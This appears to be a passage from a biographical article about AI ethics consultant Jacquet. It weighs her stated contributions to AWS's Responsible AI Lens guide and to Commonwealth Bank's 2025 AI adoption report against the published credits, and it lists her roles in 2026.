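Consulting work is usually confidential, but Jacquet spoke on Technology & Security about two recent projects. She said she had worked with AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, on its guide to responsible AI, and had helped Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, with a public report on its use of AI.

AWS published its *Responsible AI Lens* on 19 November 2025. It is for teams building an AI system for one specific purpose, and it covers eight areas, from describing that purpose to monitoring the finished system and eventually retiring it. Each area has questions and suggested practices.

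AWS gives the example of a program that writes descriptions of flats for sale. Its builders should ask whether the text is equally welcoming to different groups of buyers, invents features, or reveals private details about the owners. They decide which questions apply. AWS warns that the guide is not a compliance checklist and that each organisation must work out for itself how to meet laws and standards, including ISO/IEC 42001.

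Jacquet emphasised the first area most. She said, without giving a source, that about three quarters of AI incidents happened because people did not understand the requirements of the product or service they were developing. She said a team should first establish what the law requires, whether it has suitable data and whether anyone needs the system. She gave the example of hospitals, where one badly designed system after another goes unused by staff.

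AWS does not mention Jacquet in the guide's introduction. Its announcement credits "collaboration across AWS teams", meaning its own scientists and customer advisers, and names no outside contributor. Companies often leave consultants out of such credits, so the omission does not contradict her account, but the evidence for her part in the guide is her own statement.

Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) describes the bank's AI policy, its governance and a number of working systems as they stood at the end of December 2025. The bank released the report on 5 February 2026 and said no other Australian bank had published one like it. One system gives each online or telephone card payment a risk score. The bank says the score made its fraud alerts over 14% more accurate on average and cut potential losses by about $29 million.

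Jacquet praised the report for showing that Australian companies were doing serious work on AI, and for its examples of fraud detection and chatbots, where the bank had started with problems it already understood. She had helped with the report, so she was not a neutral reviewer. She also conceded that the bank could not publish everything, partly for security reasons.

Commonwealth Bank's announcement, *CommBank releases Australian-first report outlining how it is adopting AI* (2026), names Alex Matthews, an executive, as the lead on the report and does not mention Jacquet. The report credits Gradient Institute with guidance on the bank's AI practices. As with AWS, her role is plausible, but what she did for the bank is unknown.

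### Roles in 2026

The most recent account of Jacquet's positions is *Scaling AI Responsibly*, an undated episode of Technology & Security. She refers to the Commonwealth Bank report as already published, so the recording is from February 2026 or later. The episode summary lists three current roles: chief executive of Ethical AI Consulting, chair of Australia's AI standards committee and OECD AI expert. In the interview, Jacquet adds her membership of the New South Wales committee and speaks of the federal expert group in the past tense. Neither she nor her host mentions Data61, the UNSW board or the Australian Computer Society, so those positions may have ended.
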